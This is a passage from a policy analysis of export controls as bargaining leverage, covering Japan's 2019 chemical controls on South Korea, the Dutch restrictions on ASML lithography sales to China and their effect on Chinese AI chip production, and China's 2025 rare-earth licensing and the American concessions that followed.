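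The evidence for wider effects is weaker. South Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands fell by 98.6% in the third quarter of 2019, and Makioka and Zhang suggest that chipmakers delayed buying machines for fear of lacking the chemicals to run them. But demand for memory chips was already poor that year, which was reason enough to delay. South Korean exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose more than eightfold, perhaps because Samsung and SK Hynix were moving production to their Chinese plants. Companies usually plan such moves far more than a few weeks ahead, so the controls may have contributed little to the rise.

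### How much South Korea bought from Japan

Estimates of South Korea's dependence on Japan vary widely, mainly because some customs codes cover more products than others. Countries share the first six digits of each product code and then add their own. The six-digit code for hydrogen fluoride covers both purified acid for chipmaking and cheap industrial acid, much of it from China. The one that includes fluorinated polyimide also covers many other plastics. *Japan-South Korea's Rivalry* (Dumas, 2021) used narrower data for the same year and found much higher Japanese shares for both materials. The last column below uses Korea International Trade Association figures from Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*.

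| Japan's share of South Korean imports | Six-digit codes, 2018 (Makioka and Zhang) | Narrower data, 2018 (Dumas) | Trade association, 2019 to 2022 (Asia Economy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | 44% | 32.2% to 7.7% |
| Photoresist | 88% | 88.6% | 88.3% to 77.4% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | 90% | 42.9% to 33.3% |

The columns do not form one continuous series. For example, the trade association's 2019 figure for hydrogen fluoride already includes six months of controls. The polyimide figures are the least certain. Asia Economy's *Japan Resumed Semiconductor Material Exports, but Korea's Market Share Recovery Remains Difficult* cites the same association but puts Japan's share at around 90% even after 2020, presumably under a different code.

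South Korea quickly replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride. The government named 100 strategic products in August 2019 and planned to spend 7.8 trillion won over seven years to make them domestically. By January 2020, the Korean company Soulbrain could mass-produce high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride, and Samsung announced in September that it was using Korean acid in part of its production. But Soulbrain had a head start, because its new plant was already under construction when the dispute began (Taipei Times, 2019). Japan's share had recovered to just over 20% by 2023, about half its level before the controls.

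Photoresist was much harder to replace. SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025) reports that Japan's share fell from 93.2% in 2018 to 65.4% in 2024. It gives no source for these figures, which start higher than the other series, but Japan remains the dominant supplier in every series. The series also overstate the shift away from Japanese companies, because they count resist from JSR's joint venture as Belgian. The first Korean success came only at the end of 2022, when Dongjin Semichem began mass production, and Japanese companies still dominated EUV resist in 2025.

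Buying elsewhere also cost more. Jeong In-gyo, a professor of international trade at Inha University, estimated that South Korea had been paying 110 or 120 won for materials that could have cost 100, a premium that chipmakers could easily afford.

### The Japanese suppliers' losses

The controls hurt a few Japanese companies badly. Stella Chemifa's sales fell by 21% in the third quarter of 2019 compared with a year earlier, and its operating profit fell by 88%. Morita Chemical, which sent more than 90% of its exports to South Korea, went six months without a permit, and its annual net profit fell by 90%. When shipments resumed, a Morita official told reporters that the company could not guarantee a return to earlier volumes.

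Makioka and Zhang looked at four Japanese chemical companies, including Morita. The parent firms' combined sales fell by 2.6% in 2019, 2.3% in 2020 and 10.3% in 2021. Their South Korean subsidiaries sold 56% more from 2019 to 2021 than in the previous three years. The economists ran no statistical test on these accounts, but the pattern suggests that production was moving to the country Japan was trying to pressure, beyond the reach of Japanese licensing.

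The losses were trivial for Japan as a whole. South Korea bought only about $73 million of Japanese hydrogen fluoride in 2018, and Japan's total output of the acid did not visibly fall. The political damage was greater than that sum suggests, because the companies that lost money had a clear complaint against their own government. Kwon reports that some analysts think the suppliers' poor results, along with South Korea's progress towards making its own acid, helped persuade METI to grant more permits.

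### Why chip production continued

South Korean chip production appears never to have stopped. On 10 October 2019, the trade ministry in Seoul said there were "no reports of actual damage to production", and the president's chief policy adviser had said much the same three days earlier. CISTEC translated and quoted these statements to support Japan's case, but they are still good evidence because South Korea was arguing at the WTO that the controls were harmful and had a strong reason to publicise any stoppage. Makioka and Zhang found a dip in the country's chip exports in the last quarter of 2019 but could not separate the effect of the controls from that of the slump in memory demand.

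Stopping photoresist exports would have been a much stronger measure. Japan supplied nearly nine-tenths of South Korea's photoresist imports, and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo estimated that a new resist takes up to two years to develop. Photoresist also has a short shelf life. Yet METI approved resist exports faster than hydrogen fluoride exports and relaxed the rules on resist first.

The control lists largely explain why Japan restricted hydrogen fluoride more broadly than photoresist. Japan requires licences to export goods on lists it has agreed with other governments. A list aimed at chemical weapons includes most hydrogen fluoride pure enough for chipmaking, whereas the one covering photoresist includes only the most advanced types. In 2019, EUV production was just beginning, and the resists used in mass-produced chips needed no licence. To stop those, METI would have had to create a new control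 for South Korea alone, and few governments would then have believed that it was making routine checks.

Japan also had more to lose with resist, since its sales to South Korea were worth $398 million in 2018, over five times its hydrogen fluoride sales. In January 2020, the American company DuPont announced that it would make photoresist in South Korea, which the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei saw as a possible threat to Japanese suppliers. And because Samsung and SK Hynix made more than 60% of the world's memory chips, a halt in their production would have harmed electronics makers everywhere, including in Japan. Dumas concludes that Tokyo held back to protect its international reputation and its industry, which fits the pattern of approvals.

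### The settlement of March 2023

By June 2020, South Korea said it had corrected the three failings Japan had named: suspended talks, weak controls on goods with conventional military uses, and too few export-control staff (Asia Economy's *Met Japan's demands, explained 'faithfully and sufficiently'*). Japan kept the controls, and in July the WTO set up a panel to hear South Korea's complaint.

The deadlock ended under a new South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol. On 6 March 2023, his government proposed that South Korean companies compensate the forced labourers, and it paused the WTO case. Ten days later, Yoon met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo, and METI announced that all three chemicals would return to bulk licences. METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) attributes the decision to improvements in South Korea's export controls. The timing suggests the compensation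 plan mattered more. South Korea rejoined the preferred list in July.

Japan therefore obtained a plan that spared Nippon Steel and Mitsubishi from paying, which was close to what Abe had wanted. The chemical controls may not have contributed much to this. Seoul offered the plan 44 months after the controls began, when South Korea had already replaced most of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride, and Pacific Forum (2023) attributes the offer to a political decision by Yoon. The controls did give Tokyo something to offer in return. But Seoul's promise to withdraw its WTO complaint was hardly a gain for Japan, since the complaint was about the controls themselves.

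The plan also left the legal dispute unresolved. In December 2025, South Korea's Supreme Court upheld another compensation order against Nippon Steel, and about 50 similar lawsuits were under way, according to Jiji Press' *S. Korea's Top Court Finalizes Compensation Order for Nippon Steel* (2025). The court ruled against the company again in August 2026.

### From a licensing delay to an embargo

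Japan clearly had the legal power to act, which is one of the four tests. METI needed only three days to put its rule into effect, and it could then hold back one chemical while releasing another. The dispute also showed that uncertainty alone can prompt a buyer to look for substitutes. Seoul subsidised alternatives to all three chemicals and Samsung found a Belgian source of resist, although Japan's total resist exports barely changed. A supplier can therefore suffer some of the long-term losses of an embargo without doing the damage that might make the buyer yield.

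South Korea's losses were never large enough to show how long Samsung or SK Hynix could have operated without Japanese photoresist, or whether their government would have given in. South Korea's refusal to yield in 2019 is therefore weak evidence that an embargo would have failed. The steady trade in photoresist is better evidence of how Japan licensed exports than of how much South Korea depended on them.

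An embargo would also have caused problems that the delay avoided. Tokyo would have needed Belgium's help, or direct pressure on JSR, to close the Belgian route. South Korea responded to the delay by filing complaints and removing Japan from its list of trusted trading partners, but it could have responded to an embargo by withholding memory chips. Both governments could back down from the milder dispute fairly easily, partly because Japan had never admitted making a threat.

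The same licensing rule would have much greater force in 2026. EUV is now in mainstream use, so METI could threaten current production without adding anything to its control list.

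## The denial of ASML tools to China, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, the Netherlands has refused to let ASML sell EUV machines to China. In 2023 and 2024, it also began requiring licences for the company's better immersion DUV machines, which shine light through water. The Dutch government acted largely at Washington's request, not as a middle power restraining a larger state on its own initiative. But the negotiations tested how much influence ASML gave the Netherlands over the United States, and Chinese chipmaking since then is the best evidence of what a long denial of machines can do.

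### From the EUV refusal to the January 2023 deal

American officials began lobbying The Hague in 2018 to revoke ASML's licences for its most advanced machines, according to Bocconi University's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*. The next year, the Dutch government stopped granting licences to export EUV machines to China. Later accounts attribute this decision to different governments, but they are compatible, since Dutch officials had the legal power and American officials applied the pressure. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a Dutch ban, while The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* describes an American one. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026) credits the first Trump administration with pressing the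 Dutch to act.

On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of 11 types of American equipment for making advanced chips. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives two reasons why Washington moved before its allies. Chinese companies were buying tools as fast as they could, and American officials wanted to show that the United States would not ask allies to bear costs it would not bear itself.

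The United States took a risk by acting alone. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The Netherlands and Japan also made more than 99% of the world's main lithography machines in 2019, so the United States needed their cooperation to restrict those machines too.

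President Joe Biden raised the immersion machines with Prime Minister Mark Rutte in January 2023, and by the end of the month the United States had reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan, which none of the three governments published. CSIS attributes the secrecy to fear of Chinese retaliation. Dutch law made secrecy easier because officials could tighten some controls without announcing it, for example by making refusal the default for licence applications instead of judging each one on its merits.

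### The Dutch and American rules

The rules that followed relied on a measure called dedicated chuck overlay, which describes how precisely a machine aligns a new pattern with an earlier one. A lower number means more precise alignment, which matters most to a chipmaker that splits one layer across several exposures, because the partial patterns have to fit together.

| Date | Government | What needed a licence | ASML machines affected |
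|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less | NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i |
| October 2023 | United States | Overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres, if the buyer would use the machine for advanced chips | NXT:1970i and 1980i |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | The same overlay range as the American rule | NXT:1970i and 1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | Re-exports covered by new foreign direct product rules | ASML machines sent to China from third countries |

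Japan extended its own licensing to 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, including tools for DUV lithography.

In October 2023, the United States claimed jurisdiction over exports of some Dutch lithography machines. It normally controls a foreign product containing American parts only if those parts exceed a set share of the product's value. For these machines, the Commerce Department cut the threshold to zero, so a single American part was enough. When the Dutch government adopted the same overlay range a year later, the American rule stopped applying to Dutch exports. Dutch officials could again decide on each sale, but under limits the United States had chosen.

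China kept considerable access to ASML tools despite the controls. Fortune (2024) reported in April 2024 that the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing machines that Chinese customers already owned. CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026) notes that ASML was still selling and servicing equipment in China two years later. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would ban the sale and servicing of immersion machines there.

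### Dylan's interviews with former officials

Dylan's study treats the 2022 to 2024 talks as a favourable test of a middle power's leverage. If ASML's monopoly could not give the Netherlands influence over Washington, a weaker chokepoint would be unlikely to do better. Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials who took part in the talks, and coded their answers to compare them.

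The interviews support the view that, without American pressure, the Dutch would not have restricted immersion machines as soon as they did. They had good commercial reasons to wait. China accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion sales in 2024, and the company spent €16 billion that year on suppliers, most of them in the Netherlands and elsewhere in the European Union.

Dylan also asked why Washington had not used the foreign direct product rule against Dutch exports from the start. The main reason was the alliance, since Biden had promised to repair relations with allies and his officials valued voluntary cooperation for its own sake. Some also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. No former American official named fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for restraint. One called the rule a "pistol on the table", and several said they should have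 moved faster or pushed harder.

This finding is stronger because the same officials knew that ASML gave the Netherlands control of a chokepoint, and still did not count its possible use against the United States as a reason to hold back. However, Dylan's text does not give the number of interviewees, and former officials may be reluctant to admit that a small ally worried them.

The Dutch also never threatened to withhold machines from American buyers or from TSMC. The interviews therefore show that the unspoken possibility of withholding them had little effect on Washington, but not how Washington would respond to an explicit threat with a deadline.

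### American technology in ASML's machines

ASML's ties to the United States began with the EUV research that produced its monopoly. Congress cut public funding for this research in 1996, and the American chipmaker Intel formed a consortium to continue it. Tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out, but ASML was allowed to join and received a licence to make EUV machines. In 2001, it bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which also held a licence. This left ASML as the only lithography maker with access to the American EUV patents.

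Those patents probably matter less now, since American patents generally last 20 years from filing. But ASML still depends on the United States for its EUV light source, which its subsidiary Cymer builds in San Diego with lasers from the German company Trumpf. The laser hits 50,000 falling droplets of tin a second, each of them twice, to create a plasma that gives off EUV light. Each source contains more than 450,000 components. ASML also has a large research site in Connecticut and makes wafer inspection tools in California. Tech Policy Press notes that such ties expose ASML to the foreign direct product rule. AEI adds that the rule could also reach DUV machines, for which Cymer makes light sources.

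American control has limits. The German company Zeiss has a monopoly on the mirrors ASML uses, so the United States could not build an EUV machine alone. Stopping Cymer's exports would also hurt American chip buyers.

In the dispute over China, though, Washington could forbid ASML to sell particular machines to China without stopping Cymer's exports or ASML's other sales. This would do little harm to American buyers. The Dutch had no equally selective reply. They could have withheld machines from TSMC or Intel, but ASML would then have lost some of its most important customers, and Washington could also have retaliated through finance or defence. One interviewee could hardly imagine the Dutch winning such an exchange.

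### The argument that the Dutch did have influence

A small state can influence a large one without threatening it. *Small state influence in high stakes games* (van Veen, 2024) draws on research into strategies such as delaying implementation, applying an agreement only partly and demanding benefits in return for cooperation. Van Veen proposes that ASML gives the Netherlands more resources of its own in such bargaining but weakens its support from other small states. Other European Union members have no comparable company to protect and may prefer not to anger China over ASML.

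The American controls of October 2022 can be seen as a concession. They hurt American toolmakers, especially Lam Research, and addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, publicly called them a "down payment" after allies had asked Washington to share the cost. Dylan counters that the United States would not have imposed the controls unless it expected them to hamper Chinese chipmaking. Both can be true, but if Washington wanted the controls anyway, they are weak evidence of Dutch influence.

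The evidence of Dutch delay looks more persuasive. CEPA, a think tank on European policy, says the Dutch resented American bullying and were reluctant to give up revenue. After the January 2023 deal, the Dutch took five months to publish their first rule. In September they granted licences that let ASML continue some restricted shipments until January 2024. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. AEI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion.

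The Dutch government did not plan all of this. The negotiators had agreed on the timetable beforehand, according to Dylan, and the scale of ASML's sales surprised the Dutch government. When American officials objected, the government revoked the licences for two of the most advanced immersion models. Rutte reportedly reprimanded ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink. Most of the machines sold in 2024 were from the 1980 series, which Chinese companies making older chips could still buy legally.

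The American rule of October 2023 may have suited the Dutch government, since ministers could tell Beijing that Washington had forced them. The Netherlands gained some time, money and political cover, and had some influence over when and how the restrictions arrived, but there is little evidence that it could have prevented them. It was also negotiating how it would help with an American policy, which is easier than making Washington accept limits on American companies.

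### Chinese output of AI processors

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI processors, makes far fewer than Nvidia, and each is much less powerful. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. In computing power, Huawei's output equals about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which first shipped in 2022. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, which equals about 23 million. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that its supply could not keep up.

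The lack of EUV machines mainly limits how powerful each processor can be. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, whereas TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to reach no more than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process by the end of the decade. On paper, Nvidia's B300 performs almost seven times as many low-precision calculations a second as Huawei's Ascend 950. Chip size, design and power use also contribute to that gap.

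Lithography does not limit the number of processors Huawei can make in 2026. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below in 2026, or 720,000 a year. Huawei's Ascend 950 contains two processor chips of about 400 square millimetres each, and roughly 140 of these fit on a wafer. Huawei would therefore need about 21,000 wafers for 1.5 million processors if every chip worked. AEI reports yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. Even at that yield, Huawei would need only about 107,000 wafers, or 15% of SMIC's forecast capacity. The calculation is rough, partly because some of Huawei's processors use larger chips stockpiled from TSMC, but the margin is wide.

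AEI's estimate is more alarming, at several million wafers a year at the 7-nanometre level from the 90 or so machines bought in 2024. But it starts from each machine's theoretical maximum of 2.4 million exposures a year, and chipmakers also need immersion machines for ordinary products. AEI wants tighter controls, but it is right that SMIC's existing machines could support much higher production if Huawei had enough memory.

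### The effect of the December 2024 memory controls

In December 2024, the United States restricted sales of HBM to China, including memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea. Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend processors. Investigators who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading processor in 2025, found memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026, so the controls are only now having their full effect.

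Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how Huawei is coping.

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 processors | Estimated processors |
|---|---|
| Ordinary memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| HBM from the 2024 stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| HBM made in China | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the processors therefore have no HBM. They probably use a type of memory common in phones and laptops, which can deliver 1.6 terabytes a second, half the rate of the memory in the older 910C. Huawei sells the version without HBM for processing users' prompts, which requires more calculation and less memory traffic than generating the replies. It reserves its scarce HBM for a version whose memory delivers 4 terabytes a second.

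The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* puts CXMT, China's largest memory maker, more than two generations behind its foreign rivals and attributes the gap to a lack of advanced equipment. Controls on tools therefore strengthen the controls on memory.

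Epoch AI still expects Chinese production to grow quickly. Its model separates Nvidia's lead over what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone into two parts:

computing gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

In the model, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which makes its total computing power nearly 200 times as large. By 2028, the HBM gap falls to 11 times, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte rises to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times. The memory controls would then matter less, and China's weaker processors, partly a result of having no EUV machines, would matter more.

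Large-scale smuggling would not close the gap either. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. These projections are for a cut-off that affects China alone, with Nvidia still receiving EUV-made chips and Korean memory.

### Workarounds with DUV machines

SMIC, which was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022, makes them by exposing the most detailed layers two, three or four times on DUV machines. AEI estimates that SMIC therefore needs one and a half to two times as many hours on immersion machines per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs an estimated 40 to 50% more than TSMC's. A commercial chipmaker with access to EUV would not choose this method, but China's government and Huawei have accepted the expense.

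The method also makes SMIC dependent on ASML, because immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides at Chinese factories. CNAS cites a report that Chinese chipmakers are upgrading old ASML machines to make 7-nanometre chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), they are also using independent engineers and grey-market parts to prepare for a ban on servicing. Nobody knows how long they could sustain production that way.

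A Chinese state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, has begun making immersion machines, according to Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (July 2026). It reportedly planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML ships about 130 in a typical year. SMIC and other customers will use the first machines for testing, and Aishengna has published no data on their speed or precision. Tom's Hardware compares the underlying design to an ASML model introduced in 2008.

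These machines still depend on foreign components, many of them Japanese. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the leading Chinese model uses Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Huawei is funding the companies involved and persuading chip factories to try their machines. Persuading them may matter as much as the money, because Chinese lithography companies had lacked customers willing to risk production on unproven equipment.

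### Progress towards a Chinese EUV machine

In early 2025, a team in Shenzhen completed a prototype that produces EUV light, according to a Reuters investigation that Tom's Hardware summarises. The programme employs more than 3,000 researchers, including former ASML engineers. The prototype had not yet printed a wafer. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, though people involved consider 2030 more realistic.

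The power of the light source is a major obstacle, because a weak source takes longer to expose each wafer. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, while a group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100. In October 2026, the Shanghai company Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt source, with 2.5% of the power of ASML's (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). The company said 90% of the source's components were Chinese and promised a commercial version within three to five years.

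A complete machine also needs mirrors and precise moving stages, and it must run for months without frequent faults. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade. One, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected that China was publicising prototypes partly to convince Washington that its restrictions were pointless.

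ASML took about 13 years to get from a prototype to volume use. At that pace, China's 2025 prototype would lead to volume use in 2038. Chinese engineers could be quicker, since they know which approach works and some of them helped ASML develop it. But they have to replace a network of specialised suppliers that ASML could buy from.

China might also obtain a machine or its parts illegally. In mid-2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that an EUV machine might have reached China, but Washington has published no evidence. ASML replied that it knew the location of all 340 EUV machines it had made and that none was in China. The Economist reports that many industry experts think it highly unlikely that an entire machine was diverted, though some think related components may have reached China through suppliers or other intermediaries.

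### How much the denial slowed China

China still had no working substitute for EUV seven years after the Dutch refusal. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's processors trail Nvidia's by three to four years and will continue to do so until at least 2030. The Dutch refusal accounts for part of this gap, but no study has separated its effect from those of the other restrictions. The United States also cut Huawei off from TSMC and limited China's access to AI processors, memory and other tools. Even without any restrictions, Nvidia's better designs and software would have given it some lead.

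Huawei's lag behind Nvidia also does not measure how far Chinese AI developers trail American ones, because Chinese companies can use foreign processors. The Trump administration has agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China. Only some of the latest EUV machines can make that chip, and China is not allowed to buy them. The Economist reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, finds that decision hard to reconcile with demands that ASML stop selling older machines.

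The restrictions have encouraged China to replace foreign equipment and chips with domestic ones. Chinese suppliers' share of equipment purchases by the country's chip factories rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years to 2025, and since the end of that year the government has required at least half the equipment for new capacity to be domestic. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects the two Chinese chip designers to dominate the country's market for AI servers. Beijing wanted self-sufficiency before 2019, but the restrictions gave factories a stronger reason to accept inferior Chinese products.

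Chinese companies supplied more than 40% of the country's etching and film-deposition tools in 2025 but only 18% of its lithography equipment, mostly for older chips and packaging. So far, denying China EUV machines has delayed it more than it has helped it replace them. Restrictions on immersion machines have been less effective, because ASML sold hundreds of them to China before and during the restrictions, which gave Chinese companies both production capacity and time to develop their own.

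Washington wanted to slow Chinese chipmaking, and did not offer to restore EUV sales if Beijing accepted limits on AI. China responded by spending more on substitutes and later by restricting exports of rare earths. China's experience shows how long a buyer can struggle to replace ASML, but it is little evidence of whether the same loss could make the buyer agree to a restraint.

ASML has coped well with losing Chinese business. China's share of its system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 and 20% in 2026, but demand for AI chips elsewhere more than made up for the decline, and in July 2026 the company raised its forecast for annual revenue to between €43 billion and €45 billion. A cut-off aimed at the United States would hit that demand directly, so it would cost the Netherlands far more than the restrictions on China have.

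## China's rare-earth controls, a cut-off that moved Washington

In 2025, the United States eased tariffs and export restrictions on China after Beijing limited exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, engine coatings and chipmaking equipment. This is the best recent test of whether withholding an input can change American policy. The parallel is inexact because China is far larger than any middle power and wanted relief from American trade measures, not limits on AI.

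China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Other countries have deposits, but the elements are so chemically similar that separating them requires specialised plants, which take years to build. Dysprosium and terbium matter most to carmakers because small amounts keep a motor's magnets working at high temperatures.

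### The 2010 interruption of Japan's supplies

On 7 September 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coastguard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan arrested the captain. About two weeks later, traders reported that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. Beijing denied it, and researchers still disagree about how complete the stoppage was. Japan released the captain on 24 September, days after the first reports and before its factories could have run short. China had also suspended high-level contacts and detained four Japanese citizens, so the loss of rare earths probably had little to do with the release.

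Japan then bought roughly 90% of its rare earths from China. It responded with stockpiles, recycling and investment in foreign mines, including $250 million from a government financing agency for the Australian company Lynas, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. In May 2025, about 14 years after Japan began investing abroad, Lynas became the first company outside China to produce dysprosium oxide in commercial quantities. By then, China's share of Japan's supply had fallen to around 60%, but Japan still relied on China for most of the heavier elements.

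### The April 2025 licensing rules

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) began requiring licences to export seven of the heavier rare earths and magnets containing them. MOFCOM's *Announcement No. 18 of 2025* (2025) covers exports to every country. Its stated aims were national security and non-proliferation, according to the IEA's *Export controls on certain medium and heavy rare earth items* (2025). The licence requirement meant that China, like Japan in 2019, could put pressure on its customers by handling applications slowly, without declaring a ban. By mid-June, it had approved only about a quarter of several hundred applications, according to an estimate in CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*.

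Shortages reached car factories within about five weeks. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May. This was planned downtime brought forward, according to Argus Media's *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant*, so Ford may have lost little output overall. But its chief executive, Jim Farley, said in June that the company had been forced to shut factories and was living "hand-to-mouth", Fortune (2025) reported. Suzuki suspended production of most Swift models in Japan from 26 May, 52 days after the controls began, according to Just Auto. By early June, several European suppliers had closed plants or production lines, and a German magnet maker was warning that car factories could be idle by mid-July.

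These stoppages were short and scattered, and most car production continued. The prospect of more closures created more pressure than the stoppages themselves. Rare earths go into seat belts, speakers, power steering and many other parts, so a shortage of a few grams could stop a car from being finished.

### The first American concessions

On 11 May, American and Chinese officials in Geneva agreed to a 90-day truce. The United States cut its new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%, and China cut its own from 125% to 10%. Rare earths probably played only a small part, because car plants were just beginning to stop production and the tariffs were already severely restricting trade in both directions.

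China continued to delay licences after Geneva, and Trump accused it of breaking the agreement. On 28 May, his administration ordered American companies to stop selling chip-design software to China and said it would revoke Chinese students' visas. It also suspended licences for jet engines and their parts and restricted exports of ethane, a raw material for China's petrochemical plants, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) cited a person familiar with the administration's discussions, who said Washington had "escalated to de-escalate", adding restrictions to make China back down on rare earths.

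In June, the two sides agreed in London that China would supply rare earths and magnets first. In return, the United States would admit Chinese students and withdraw its new restrictions on software, ethane and jet engines. It lifted the software restrictions in early July, according to The Spokesman-Review.

Washington also reversed a restriction on AI chips. In April, it had begun requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20, a weaker AI processor designed for the Chinese market, and in July it agreed to grant them. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said (Malay Mail, 2025). China's commerce ministry contradicted him, saying Washington had acted on its own initiative (Wang, 2025).

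Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip" but also argued that Huawei already made an equivalent processor, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). A month earlier, he had denied that the London agreement was a quid pro quo. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said that China had tried for more than 40 years to make such controls negotiable and had finally succeeded. He added that American allies would wonder why they should restrict their own exports of chipmaking equipment if Washington was willing to trade away its controls.

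### The October extension

At the end of September 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned by at least 50%. On 9 October, China announced much wider controls of its own, adding five rare earths, processing equipment, and some battery and graphite materials. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) also claimed authority over goods made abroad, much as the American foreign direct product rule does.

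Under the notice, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, chipmaking materials and components if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. One dollar's worth of dysprosium in a $1,000 motor module would be enough. Each seller would have to pass a declaration to the next buyer, so the licensing requirement followed the material through the supply chain. MOFCOM would in principle refuse military buyers. It would decide case by case on goods for making advanced chips or the equipment that produces them, and on goods for AI research with potential military uses.

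The clauses on foreign-made goods were to take effect on 1 December. Trump responded by threatening an additional 100% tariff, but dropped the threat when he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October (Fortune, 2025). China suspended the new controls before most foreign companies had to apply for licences. The spring shortages had already shown that Beijing could stop American factories, so this time an announcement was enough to get Washington to agree to a deal within three weeks.

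The table gives the main terms from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

| Government | Concession | When the original measure began |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Cut its fentanyl-related tariff by 10 percentage points | February and March 2025 |
| United States | Suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year | September 2025 |
| United States | Suspended measures against Chinese shipping for a year | October 2025 |
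| China | Suspended the October export controls for a year | October 2025 |
| China | Promised general licences for American users of rare earths and four other materials | From 2023 |
| China | Suspended its retaliatory tariffs | March 2025 |
| China | Promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year until 2028 | No single measure |

All three American concessions, like the London concessions, reversed measures less than a year old. China persuaded Washington to give up recent gains, which is easier than persuading it to accept a new restraint. The United States kept its older ban on selling China the most advanced AI processors. It later went further and allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, but that decision was not among the published terms of this deal.

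### The truce in late 2026

The October controls are still suspended, but the April licensing rules remain in force. Trade data do not support the White House's description of China's promise of general licences as the "de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023. China exported 17 tons of yttrium to the United States between April and December 2025, according to CSIS, compared with 333 tons in the eight months before the controls. When magnet exports recovered in November 2025, shipments to Europe were 60% higher than a year earlier, while American imports were 11% lower.

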